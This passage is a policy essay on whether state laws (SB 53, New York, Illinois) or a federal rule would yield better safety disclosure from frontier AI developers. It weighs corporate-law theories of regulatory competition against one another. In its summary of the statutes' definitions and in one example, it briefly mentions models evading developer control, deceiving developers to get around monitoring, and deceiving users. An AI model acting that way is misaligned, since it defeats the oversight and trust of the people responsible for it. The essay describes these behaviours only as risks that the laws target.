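# State competition or a single federal rule: which produces better disclosure from frontier AI developers

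## What frontier AI developers disclose and who sets the rules

Frontier AI disclosure is the information that companies building the most capable AI models give the public and government about the models' dangers and what the companies do to contain them. Until the start of 2026, American developers mostly decided for themselves what to disclose. California now has a disclosure law in force, New York and Illinois have laws that begin to apply in January 2027, and members of Congress and the White House have proposed national rules that would displace some or all of this state law. People who agree that developers should disclose more still disagree about whether several state legislatures should write the rules, each watching the others, or Congress should write one rule for the whole country.

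The models at issue are foundation models, which developers train on broad data so that one system can do many kinds of work. "Frontier" usually means the most capable of these at a given moment, as it does in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested. Companies need to be able to calculate whether a law covers their models, so the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. New York, Illinois and the main federal bill use the same number.

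Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. The three state laws place heavier duties on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An independent laboratory with plenty of investment but little revenue could therefore train an enormous model and still have only the lighter duties.

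The laws concern catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes bias, lost jobs and harm to children who talk to chatbots, some of which legislatures address in other laws.

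All three states required developers to publish and report information but largely let them choose their own safety measures. The American Enterprise Institute, in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), called mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Bommasani and colleagues found that the industry had no settled norms for transparency and remained opaque in important areas. California's legislators accepted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that some reported too little, or too unevenly, to protect the public.

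### The four kinds of disclosure

New York and Illinois borrowed most of California's text, so SB 53 serves as the model for all three.

A frontier AI framework is a standing document that describes how a large developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it applies at those thresholds, its use of outside evaluators, and its protection of model weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run a copy of the model). The developer, not the state, sets these thresholds, but it is then legally bound by them. In California, a large developer that violates its own framework can be penalized up to $1 million per violation.

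California requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a model, with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers often publish this sort of material already in a "system card" or "model card", and California accepts that format. The duty begins only when a developer makes a model available for third parties to use, so a model kept inside the company needs no public report, however capable it is.

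For those models, the law relies on confidential reports. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. The duty applies to "any assessment", so what the agency learns depends on which assessments the developer has carried out.

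Incident reports are also confidential. A critical safety incident is any of these:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

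Only the deception clause covers events in which nobody has yet been harmed. If a thief copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would have no duty to report the theft as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt. That is a surprisingly high bar for a system the legislature meant to give early warning of "ongoing and emerging risks". Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours under the New York and Illinois laws. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require a report to a suitable public authority within 24 hours.

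### The law in December 2026

Three states have frontier disclosure laws, and only California's is in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *U.S. AI Law*, 2026). New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought the act close to California's (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, *The new frontier*). The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but it doesn't require large developers to publish a framework or hire an auditor until January 1, 2028. The law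 firm Davis Wright Tremaine writes in a client note that the three laws are similar enough to amount to a de facto national standard (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Congress has passed no statute on the subject. In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new majorities take over in January. The main House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Trahan is now rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Any bill will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto, and Democrats don't have two-thirds in either. Lau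 and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress, since Democrats also gained six governorships and now hold 30.

A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject. Both are called preemption. States can preempt local rules too. California's SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco cannot add its own.

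Federal preemption can set a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling bars states from requiring more than federal law does. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would set a ceiling by barring states from adding "new substantive obligations" governing how developers disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A floor sets a federal minimum and leaves stricter state laws alone. Trahan's outline of her rewrite, which she released on November 19, takes this form, though she has not yet published the full text. If the federal rule allowed three days for incident reports, a state could require them within 24 hours in every case under a floor but not under a ceiling. A floor leaves open who decides whether a state law is "more protective" when it is stricter on one point and looser on another.

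The Trump administration has also tried to curb state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly preempt some of those laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor an agency can override state law this way. The administration can also put political pressure on state legislators, which does not depend on that legal argument. A Utah bill with similar duties died in the state senate this year after the White House wrote to the senate majority leader calling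 it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### What counts as better disclosure

A rule can improve disclosure in one respect and worsen it in another, so this report judges disclosure by seven criteria, not just by how much developers disclose.

- Who is covered. A gap here is hard to make up elsewhere, because excellent reports from four companies reveal nothing about a fifth. The state laws reach widely. By the reading in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, they apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which in effect means every major one in the world. The computing threshold may age badly, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, the first by January 1, 2027.

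- How specific the content is. "We test our models for biological risk" satisfies nobody who wants to know which test, what score would trigger stronger safeguards, and what the model scored. The laws mostly ask for descriptions and summaries, which leaves the developer plenty of room. New York wants the framework to set things out "in detail", two words that California's law lacks.

- Whether anyone checks it. All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but an attorney general has to learn that a statement is false before suing over it. An auditor with access to unredacted documents is a stronger check, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require an independent audit every year from 2028. California has since passed two laws that create a framework for independent AI audits and a state registry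 of auditors, which CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes.

- How fast it arrives. Officials and the public run on very different clocks. A California agency should hear of an incident within 15 days, while the law promises everyone else only anonymous, aggregated information in a yearly report to the legislature and the governor. Those reports begin in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

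- Whether firms can be compared. Each developer defines its own danger thresholds, so two companies can comply fully and still publish frameworks that a reader cannot set side by side. Illinois requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable. That helps with collecting them, and does little about the different yardsticks inside.

- Whether changes are visible. A developer that quietly loosens a commitment has told readers less than one that never made it. Under all three laws a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The developer makes the first judgement about what is material.

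- What it costs. The bill includes staff time, duplicate filings and any delay to useful products, as well as the regulator's own budget, which New York will recover from the large developers. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that inconsistent state rules weigh most on smaller businesses, as Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports. The argument has more force against state AI laws in general than against laws whose heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue.

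More disclosure can do harm. A full description of how a company guards its model weights would help someone steal them, and a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could be worse. Developers may therefore redact what they publish to protect cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those same concerns allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why. The California Legislature kept incident reports out of public records for a similar reason, saying that they might endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident.

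Developers may also redact trade secrets. When a rival learns a training method from a safety report, the company that disclosed it loses and the rival gains. Economists call the company's loss an interfirm cost, and for society as a whole the rival's gain offsets it. When a disclosure helps an attacker, the attacker's gain does not offset the harm. A company deciding for itself has good reason to hold back in both cases, which is one reason to expect underdisclosure, meaning less disclosure than would be best for society.

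### Four answers

Scholars of corporate and securities law have long debated whether state competition or a federal rule would do better on these measures, and have given four main answers.

Some argue that states competing for companies will require too little disclosure, because each fears driving firms away and most of the people disclosure protects live elsewhere. Others argue that competition leads to roughly the right level, because governments that demand costly, useless paperwork lose firms to those that require only useful disclosure. A third group expects strict states to raise standards elsewhere, since a company that must comply with California's rules may find it simplest to follow them everywhere, and other legislatures can copy the text. A fourth wants a single national rule, arguing that the risks cross state lines and that complying with many overlapping laws costs more than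 the resulting disclosure is worth.

Few people in the AI debate hold one of these positions without qualification. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and has since called for robust national regulation. At a panel in Washington on December 1, 2026, which Keith covered, Schruers asked for a single standard across all 50 states, and Butler said Congress should match the strongest protections that states have already written. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the failed Utah bill, called the states "laboratories of democracy" and opposed broad preemption. But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines, the kind the three frontier laws address, to the federal government.

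## The argument that competing jurisdictions require too little disclosure

The fear that states will undercut each other on disclosure grew out of an older complaint about Delaware. An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law governs what its managers owe its shareholders. By January 1973, 606 of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange had incorporated in Delaware. William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, offered an explanation in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974). He argued that Delaware, which earned a large income from incorporation fees, had written rules that suited managers because managers choose where to incorporate, and that other states had then loosened their own rules to keep up. Cary called this a race for the bottom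 and wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that Cary had overlooked investors. If a state's law lets managers enrich themselves at shareholders' expense, companies incorporated there are worse investments, so their shares sell for less and raising money costs them more. A state that wants incorporations therefore has reason to offer law that shareholders like. Bebchuk (2022), in *Competing Views on the Economic Structure of Corporate Law*, traces the "race to the top" view to Winter and notes that the same reasoning applies to companies choosing a stock exchange or the jurisdiction whose securities law will govern them.

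Bebchuk accepts the logic for only part of corporate law. His much earlier article, *Federalism and the Corporation* (Bebchuk 1992), is the standard statement of when state competition fails. He argues there that on an important set of questions, states that want incorporations do better by pleasing managers than by pleasing shareholders. Takeovers are the clearest case. Shareholders usually gain when an outsider bids for their company, while managers often lose their jobs, and in the 1980s most states passed laws that made hostile bids harder. Even Romano, the leading defender of competition, counts these laws against it. *Empowering Investors* (Romano 1998) reports that share prices fell, or didn't measurably move, when states enacted them. Bebchuk's remedy is milder than Cary's. He would at least give companies the additional option of incorporating under federal law, and let shareholders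 move a company to another jurisdiction without the board's consent.

Some scholars also doubt that the states were racing at all. Kahan and Kamar (2002), in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, argue that no state except Delaware stands to gain meaningful tax revenue or legal business from incorporations. Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, thinks Delaware worries mainly about the federal government, which takes over the big issues or threatens to. States can also attract companies with things other than lax rules. Lund and Talley (2025), in *Should Corporate Law Go Private?*, list the usual explanations for Delaware's success, which include expert judges, extensive case law and a responsive legislature, though they doubt that these advantages will keep working. Half a century after Cary, Kahan (2023), in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, still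 treats it as an open question whether companies with a free choice pick the law that is best for shareholders.

Cary and Winter argued about managers and shareholders, who deal with each other and can put a price on the rules between them. Disclosure also affects people who have no dealings with the company, which makes the case against competition considerably stronger.

### Fox's argument for underdisclosure

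Romano proposed in 1998 that a company selling securities (an issuer) should choose its own securities regulator, an approach known as issuer choice. The company could stay with the SEC or opt for the law of any American state or foreign country. It would have to tell buyers which law applied, and shareholders would vote on any later change. Fox (2001) argues in *The Issuer Choice Debate* that companies with this freedom would choose rules that require less disclosure than is best for society.

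Fox concedes several points to Romano for the sake of argument, though he doesn't believe all of them. He accepts that share prices reflect the regime a company has chosen, that managers pick the regime that makes the shares worth most, and even that the company captures, through its share price, the whole benefit its disclosures bring by directing capital to better uses and keeping managers honest. His case therefore depends on costs rather than on foolish investors or crooked managers.

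Disclosure imposes two kinds of cost on a company. Operational costs are the money and staff time spent producing the information. Society bears these in full, since those resources could have been used for something else. Interfirm costs are losses to the company that are gains to its rivals, customers or suppliers. If a company reveals that one line of its business is unusually profitable, a competitor may enter the same line, a large customer may ask for a lower price, and a supplier may ask for a higher one.

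To show that the point is general, Fox imagines a company that needs no outside money. It publishes whatever raises its own cash flow, such as evidence that its products are good, and withholds the rest. If something it withheld leaks out, the company loses, while every other firm either gains or stays where it was, because it can now predict the results of its own choices a little better. If the company then sells shares to the public, it will release some of what it withheld and commit to releasing more in future, because investors pay more for a more transparent company. But it will stop when releasing the next item would cost it more than that item adds to the share price, and those costs include losses that are really other firms' gains. Some information is therefore worth releasing from society's point of view, but no company trying to maximize its share value will release it.

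Fox denies that this amounts to a race to the bottom. Romano read him as predicting minimal disclosure or none, but he says he never claimed that. He argues that companies have good reasons to disclose a lot and would do so under issuer choice, but still less than they should.

He also thinks a company captures less than the full benefit of what it discloses, although he leaves this out of his main argument for simplicity. Capital is scarce, so when a company admits that its project is weak, money goes to stronger projects elsewhere, and the company gets none of that gain. Facts about one company also help investors value others, for instance by revealing an industry trend.

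Fox can accept much of Winter's argument about incorporation and still reject Romano's about disclosure. On the assumptions he shares with Romano, the choice of Delaware affects only a company's own managers and shareholders, so the choice that raises the share price is probably right for society too. This reasoning doesn't extend to the choice of a disclosure regime, because that choice also affects people outside the company.

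### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the gaps add up. Let *d* be the amount a company discloses. Each further unit is worth 10 − *d* to society, because the most useful facts come out first, and costs society *d*, because each unit is harder to produce than the last. More disclosure is worthwhile until the benefit of another unit equals its cost, which happens when 10 − *d* = *d*, so the best level is 5.

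An interfirm cost of 2 per unit raises the company's own cost for one more unit to *d* + 2. Society's cost stays at *d*, because other firms gain the 2 that the company loses. The company then stops at 4 units, where 10 − *d* = *d* + 2. If it also captures only 8 − *d* of the benefit, it stops at 3, where 8 − *d* = *d* + 2. A jurisdiction that wants this company's business will offer a regime that requires 3.

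So far the disclosure has affected only people in business. Suppose it also makes strangers safer, by an amount worth 4 per unit, and the company receives none of that benefit. One more unit is now worth 14 − *d* to society, and the best level rises to 7, where 14 − *d* = *d*. The company's own calculation hasn't changed, so it stays at 3. Society loses the net benefit of the units between 3 and 7. The net benefit of a further unit falls steadily from 8 at level 3 (14 − 3 − 3) to zero at level 7, so the total loss is the area of a triangle, ½ × 4 × 8, or 16.

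| Situation | Best level for society | Level the company picks | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company bears all costs and receives all benefits | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Interfirm cost of 2 per unit | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Company also misses 2 per unit of the benefit | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Strangers also gain 4 per unit in safety | 7 | 3 | 16 |

With these curves, the loss grows as the square of the gap, so the safety benefit quadruples the loss by doubling the gap. It also widens the range of mandatory levels that improve on the company's choice, from between 3 and 7 to between 3 and 11. A regulator that sets the level fairly imprecisely may therefore be worth having when strangers are at risk, though it may do more harm than good when they aren't.

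### Romano's case for letting companies choose

Romano argues that a company's founders bear the cost of choosing bad rules. If they choose a regime that excuses fraud, investors will stay away or pay less for the shares, so the founders have every reason to choose rules that investors want. Small investors don't need to understand the rules to be protected. In 1995 pension funds, mutual funds and other institutions held half of all American shares by value, and since a company's shares sell at one price, the institutions' judgement protects everyone who buys at that price.

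Romano has evidence that legal rules affect what investors pay. They pay more for bonds with terms that protect creditors. Six studies of companies that moved their incorporation from one state to another found that share prices rose or showed no significant change. Bebchuk objected that a good package of laws can contain some bad ones. Romano answers that the net effect is what counts, and that companies can opt out of much of state corporate law.

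Companies also disclose more than the law requires. European companies that listed their shares in London in the 1980s and 1990s typically followed the stricter British rules, although European directives allowed them to follow their home countries' rules. *The Need for Competition in International Securities Regulation* (Romano 2001) adds the example of the American market for privately placed debt, where the SEC requires less disclosure because the buyers are sophisticated. Those buyers demand about as much information as issuers of public debt must provide.

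Her best argument, to my mind the hardest for supporters of a single rule to answer, concerns mistakes.

For decades the SEC barred companies from publishing earnings forecasts because it thought investors would take them too literally. Yet a share's value depends on future profits, so the agency was suppressing the information investors most wanted. It began allowing forecasts only in 1979. Romano thinks a single regulator can persist in such an error because it never loses companies or capital to a rival. When there are several regulators, companies and capital leave those with bad rules, which gives officials there a reason to reconsider. She points out that the SEC dropped some disclosure requirements where it faced competition, in foreign share issues and from the Eurobond market, but not for domestic shares, where it faced none.

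Romano also disputes Fox's claim that other firms gain from disclosure. If a computer company announces a patent on a far better chip, its shares might rise and its competitors' shares fall. If a steel company announces a huge new plant, its rivals might drop their own plans to expand, which would leave the market less competitive. If disclosure can hurt outsiders as easily as help them, companies left to themselves may disclose too much. Romano relies on a formal model by the accounting scholar Ronald Dye, in which companies voluntarily disclose more or less than is best, but which of the two they do depends on details a regulator could hardly know. Her argument doesn't require harm to be common. If nobody can tell whether companies disclose too much or too little, a regulator has no basis for pushing them either way.

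Even if outsiders always gain, she continues, most investors would want the stricter regime. They own shares in many companies, so their gains on a disclosing company's competitors make up for their losses on the company itself.

Her practical objection is that mandates of this kind may not work. In 1969 the SEC told companies to report profits separately for each line of business, information their competitors would want. Studies found no significant effect on share prices. The legal scholar Edmund Kitch explained that managers have so much freedom in grouping activities and allocating costs that the reports reveal little of competitive value. He argued that when a rule does threaten to expose real secrets, companies will give uninformative answers or leave the exchange.

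### Fox's replies

Fox thinks the chip example confuses the effect of the better chip with the effect of announcing it. The competitors are worse off because the chip exists, and would be even if its owner kept quiet. The announcement only brings their share prices into line with prospects that had already worsened. If anything, it helps them by giving them more time to design their own chip. The steel example is harder for him, and he concedes that an early announcement could sometimes reduce competition and leave society worse off. But a steel company would make that announcement without any rule, because it gains from scaring off rivals, whereas the dispute is over information that companies would rather withhold.

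Fox sets aside Dye's model as too narrow. It covers only founders who promise to disclose information before they know what it is, and then disclose it before selling their own shares. Fox says this rarely if ever happens. The model also accounts only for how disclosure divides risk between founders and investors. It leaves out how disclosure helps direct capital and supervise managers, which he regards as its main benefits.

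Fox asks how diversified investors' preference for a stricter regime would reach the company. Suppose a company about to sell shares announces that it will adopt the stricter regime, which will slightly reduce its profits. An investor who owns shares in its competitors benefits through those holdings, but she won't pay more for the new shares because she gets that benefit whether or not she buys them. The investors who benefit could in principle pool their money to pay the company to be stricter, but there are too many of them to arrange it.

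Shareholder votes don't solve the problem either. A shareholder gains from a switch to the stricter regime only if her percentage stake in the firms that benefit is, on average, at least as large as her stake in the company that switches. Votes would fully correct the bias only if each investor held the same percentage of every company. Index funds have grown a great deal since 2001, which strengthens Romano's argument, but investors' holdings are still far from that uniform.

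Fox says the studies of the 1969 rule looked at the wrong share prices. They measured the prices of companies that had to report, but a rule that helps competitors should raise the competitors' prices. The studies did find that the reporting companies' share prices varied less afterwards and that analysts' forecasts became more accurate, so the disclosures must have been informative. Fox suggests that a better test would be whether companies with a single line of business rose in value when the rule was introduced, since they had nothing new to report and could read everyone else's figures. He warns that the effect might be too small to detect among the other things that move share prices.

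Fox also defends disclosure questions that many companies answer with boilerplate. Romano gives plenty of examples of such answers, but Fox argues that the same question forces another company to give details, because boilerplate would be misleading in its case. The paging company PageNet, for example, had to state in its 1999 report that its auditors doubted it could survive. Romano replies that the market already knew PageNet was in trouble because its debt had been downgraded. Fox answers that PageNet had strong reasons to hide from its suppliers and customers how bad its situation was, and that it may have disclosed its problems earlier only because it knew the filing was coming.

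Fox argues convincingly that competing jurisdictions err toward too little disclosure rather than too much, at least for business information that companies want to keep private. His account of diversified investors is also convincing, since Romano never explains how their preference would lead to a higher price. But the SEC banned forecasts for decades, and Fox's arguments don't answer that objection. A regulator that can correct underdisclosure can also require the wrong things for a long time, and Fox himself says that the evidence doesn't settle whether the benefits of mandatory securities disclosure exceed its costs.

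Because the evidence on net benefits is inconclusive, much of the disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof. Romano would end the SEC's monopoly because nobody has shown that its rules produce a net gain. Fox argues that the burden should fall on people who want change, especially when theory predicts a market failure and the existing system is widely admired. He would therefore keep the monopoly, since nobody has shown a net loss.

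That maxim favoured the SEC because the SEC had already existed for almost seventy years. Frontier AI has no comparable incumbent, so the presumption for existing arrangements doesn't help either side much. The theory of market failure still applies, and it supports mandatory disclosure but does not determine which level of government should mandate it. A state rule that developers cannot escape would meet Fox's objection just as well as a federal one.

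### Frontier AI and harm to strangers

Before any law applied to them, frontier developers behaved much as both scholars would expect. Their voluntary frameworks show that competition did not reduce disclosure to zero. The gaps that California's legislators found in those frameworks fit Fox's prediction but don't prove it, because developers might also disagree in good faith about what is worth publishing.

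Disclosing information about capabilities has the clearest interfirm costs. If a developer reports that an unreleased model can do a job that everyone thought was years away, competitors learn that the job is possible and worth pursuing, just as they would learn about a profitable line of business. Test results that reveal how much a new training method helped are nearly as useful to them. Confidential reporting avoids part of this problem, because the state agency learns about the risk but competitors don't. However, it also prevents outside experts from checking the assessments or learning from them.

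Disclosing bad news has a similar cost. A developer whose tests show that its model often deceives users is in something like PageNet's position, because customers may leave or demand a discount if it publishes the results. Much of what the developer loses goes to its competitors and to customers who can now choose better.

Safety methods are a more mixed case. If a developer publishes a technique that stops a model from helping with biological weapons, rivals can use it without doing the research themselves. But the developer may lose few sales, and it may even be glad that they copied it, since a disaster at one company could bring restrictions on all of them. The interfirm cost is higher when the same technique makes the product more reliable, because customers pay for reliability. Where the cost is low, a simpler explanation for silence is that writing up a method takes skilled people's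 time and most of the benefit goes to others.

Fox's rule does not hold for details that would help an attacker, which the state laws let developers redact. He assumes that a disclosure's readers are firms that use it to make better decisions, so it can only help them. Suppose that in the worked example each unit of such detail has no safety benefit and does 8 of harm to strangers. The best level is then 1, where 10 − *d* = *d* + 8. The company bears none of that harm, so it still picks 3 and discloses too much. The theory therefore supports rules that require more disclosure of some information and permit or even require redaction of other information. Such rules are harder to write than one that only requires more disclosure.

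Most of the disclosure that the state laws cover, though, is mainly meant to improve safety, and that benefit goes to people who own no shares in the developer. Winter and Romano rely on share prices, which reflect harm to strangers only as far as investors expect the company to pay for it through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. Shareholders can lose no more than their stake. If a developer worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, at least nine tenths of the loss would fall on others, and the share price would not reflect that part beforehand. Liability works better for smaller accidents, because a large developer could pay for one that only just met the statutory definition of a catastrophe, if a court held it responsible.

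Investors would not close this gap even if they all held index funds. Someone who owns part of every company has a financial reason to care about a disaster that wrecks the economy, but not about deaths that don't reduce profits.

Romano's own writing supports drawing a line here. She excluded stockbrokers from issuer choice because a brokerage's owners would choose the regime, but the regime is meant to protect its customers. She thought reputation gave brokers some incentive to choose well, but a weaker one. Fox asked why, if diversified investors take account of everything, companies shouldn't also choose their own law on patent infringement or breach of contract. According to Fox, she answered that those laws also serve third parties' interests, and he accepted that she might be right about patents. Both answers apply more strongly to AI than to stockbroking, because a broker's customers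 can at least take their business elsewhere, while the people a model might harm may never have used it.

The same problem weakens her strongest argument, that competition exposes regulators' mistakes. When issuers leave a securities regime, their departure is evidence that the rules cost more than they are worth, because investors' money is at stake whether the issuers stay or leave. If AI developers left a state after it passed a disclosure law, the law might have required useless paperwork or information the public badly needed, and the departures would look the same either way. States that try different rules can still learn from each other, but they have to examine what the disclosures contain rather than count the companies that stay.

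Even if no company threatens to leave, a state legislature has another reason to require too little disclosure, because its voters are only some of the people at risk. About one American in nine lives in California, so a California legislator who counted only constituents would value the safety benefit in the worked example at about 0.4 per unit instead of 4. Even if that legislator counted every other cost and benefit in full, they would choose a level of about 5.2, while the best level is 7. Congress has a milder version of this problem because it answers to no one outside the United States.

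How far competition would weaken a state's disclosure rules depends on what the state could gain or lose. Kahan and Kamar argue that incorporations bring most states almost nothing, but a frontier developer's offices bring high salaries and taxes, so a state may have more reason to court one. Roe's observation also applies, since every state that legislates on AI faces the threat of federal preemption. But a developer can play states against each other only if leaving a state frees it from that state's law, and on Crowell & Moring's reading it stays covered for as long as people in the state can use its models.

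## The argument that strict states pull disclosure up

If a developer can't escape a state's law by moving its offices, the strictest state may matter more than the laxest. A company with users in California has to follow California's disclosure rules even if the other 49 states have none, and people in those states can read whatever it publishes. The case for leaving states free to legislate rests largely on this possibility. Supporters also argue that states learn from each other's attempts, and that Congress seldom acts until states push it to.

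At the December panel that Keith covered, Fiefia argued against a proposal to block some state AI laws for three years, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He thinks states can test different approaches and give Congress working examples, and he plans to reintroduce his own failed bill in the coming session. In an interview published as *Q&A* (Jenkins, 2025), he responded to the complaint about a patchwork of laws by saying that legislators from different states can share the best practices and spread them across the country. He tells fellow Republicans that "guardrails are different from roadblocks". He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, so his position supports state freedom in general more than it supports the three frontier laws.

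Butler (2025) argues in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that the basic rule for regulating a complex system that nobody yet understands well is to "start small, iterate and learn". He says blocking state laws before proposing a replacement does the opposite, and he expects any federal standard that comes with sweeping preemption to be weak.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, stresses that states can act faster than Congress. Many state legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year, so they can probably fix an outdated law, while amending a federal statute can take years even when almost everyone wants the change. In June 2026 the group published a letter to Congress in which about 200 state lawmakers from both parties opposed the three-year block (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signers included Fiefia, as well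 as Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who sponsored the New York and Illinois frontier laws. Most of the letter concerns children, artists, consumers and data centers, however, so it is weaker evidence of what the other signers think about catastrophic risk.

### Selling into a strict state

A company that wants to sell in California has to meet California's standards. If making one version of its product is cheaper than making two, it will sell the Californian version everywhere. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) credits this idea, the California effect, to the political scientist David Vogel, who wrote about it in 1995. Bradford studied the same process in the European Union, where she calls it the Brussels effect. She argues that it occurs only under five conditions: a large market, the capacity to regulate, a preference for strict rules, targets of regulation that cannot move elsewhere,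 and a product or practice that a company can't sensibly vary by place.

A market's size matters relative to the cost of complying with its rules. A European directive on recyclable car parts had little effect on American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, but it changed what Korean and Japanese manufacturers did. California, New York and Illinois together have about a fifth of the American population. The major developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them, so compliance mostly means writing more careful versions of existing documents. A company seems unlikely to give up a fifth of its American customers to avoid that.

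The states do worse on capacity, by which Bradford means expert institutions that can impose serious penalties on companies that disobey, above all by excluding them from the market. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which examines a different California law on training data, warns that enforcement would take a lot of resources and that state governments have little expertise in AI. SB 53 relies on fines, and its maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to be subject to it. In a briefing on SB 53, Americans for Responsible Innovation says enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

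An agency's weak capacity matters less when developers publish their frameworks than when they report confidentially. Any researcher can read a published framework and object publicly if the next model's transparency report omits a promised test, whereas only the agency's staff can notice that a confidential summary is vague.

Bradford's condition about strictness explains why lax states do little harm in this theory. A company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the others as well. When two jurisdictions are each stricter on different points, a company that can't separate its markets may end up following a combination stricter than either. For example, a developer with a single framework will soon have to meet both New York's requirement for detail and Illinois's requirement for an audit.

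Some states will choose to be lax. Daniel McCay, a Republican state senator in Utah, told the Associated Press that Fiefia's bill "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business" (Riccardi, 2026, *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI*). This resembles the reasoning Cary described. But Utah's decision does not reduce what California requires of the same companies. A greater worry is that California's rule may not be very strict. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that under SB 53 a developer could publish a framework saying it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it doesn't consider the risk important.

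Strict state rules also pull disclosure up only if their targets cannot easily move away. Bradford contrasts consumers, who rarely emigrate to escape a product standard, with capital, ships' flags and places of incorporation, which move easily. She would therefore expect no upward pull from Delaware's corporate law. California's AI laws tend to apply according to where users are. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), for example, cites a state law covering AI systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly users. On Crowell & Moring's reading, the frontier laws also have targets that cannot easily move away.

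Bradford's last condition, that a company can't vary its conduct from place to place, determines which disclosures spread. Sometimes the obstacle is legal. When the EU blocked General Electric from buying Honeywell, the deal ended everywhere, although American authorities had cleared it, because two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. Sometimes the obstacle is technical, as when Google found it difficult to isolate its European data and changed its practices worldwide. Often it is just cost. Dow made all its chemicals comply with EU rules because separate production would have been more expensive. Companies can easily vary other things by region. Film distributors put regional codes on DVDs, and a company can give its European workers longer holidays than its American ones.

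A published framework is very hard to confine to one state. Even if a developer blocked visitors from outside California, a single Californian could post a copy. The framework also describes how the company handles models that it trains once and offers everywhere, so a separate safety process for Californians would make little sense. If California's attorney general makes a developer carry out a promised test, users in Texas also benefit from it.

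A confidential report is more like a DVD with a regional code. The developer sends it to one agency, and other states receive nothing.

| Disclosure under California's law | Who receives it | What a reader in Texas gets |
|---|---|---|
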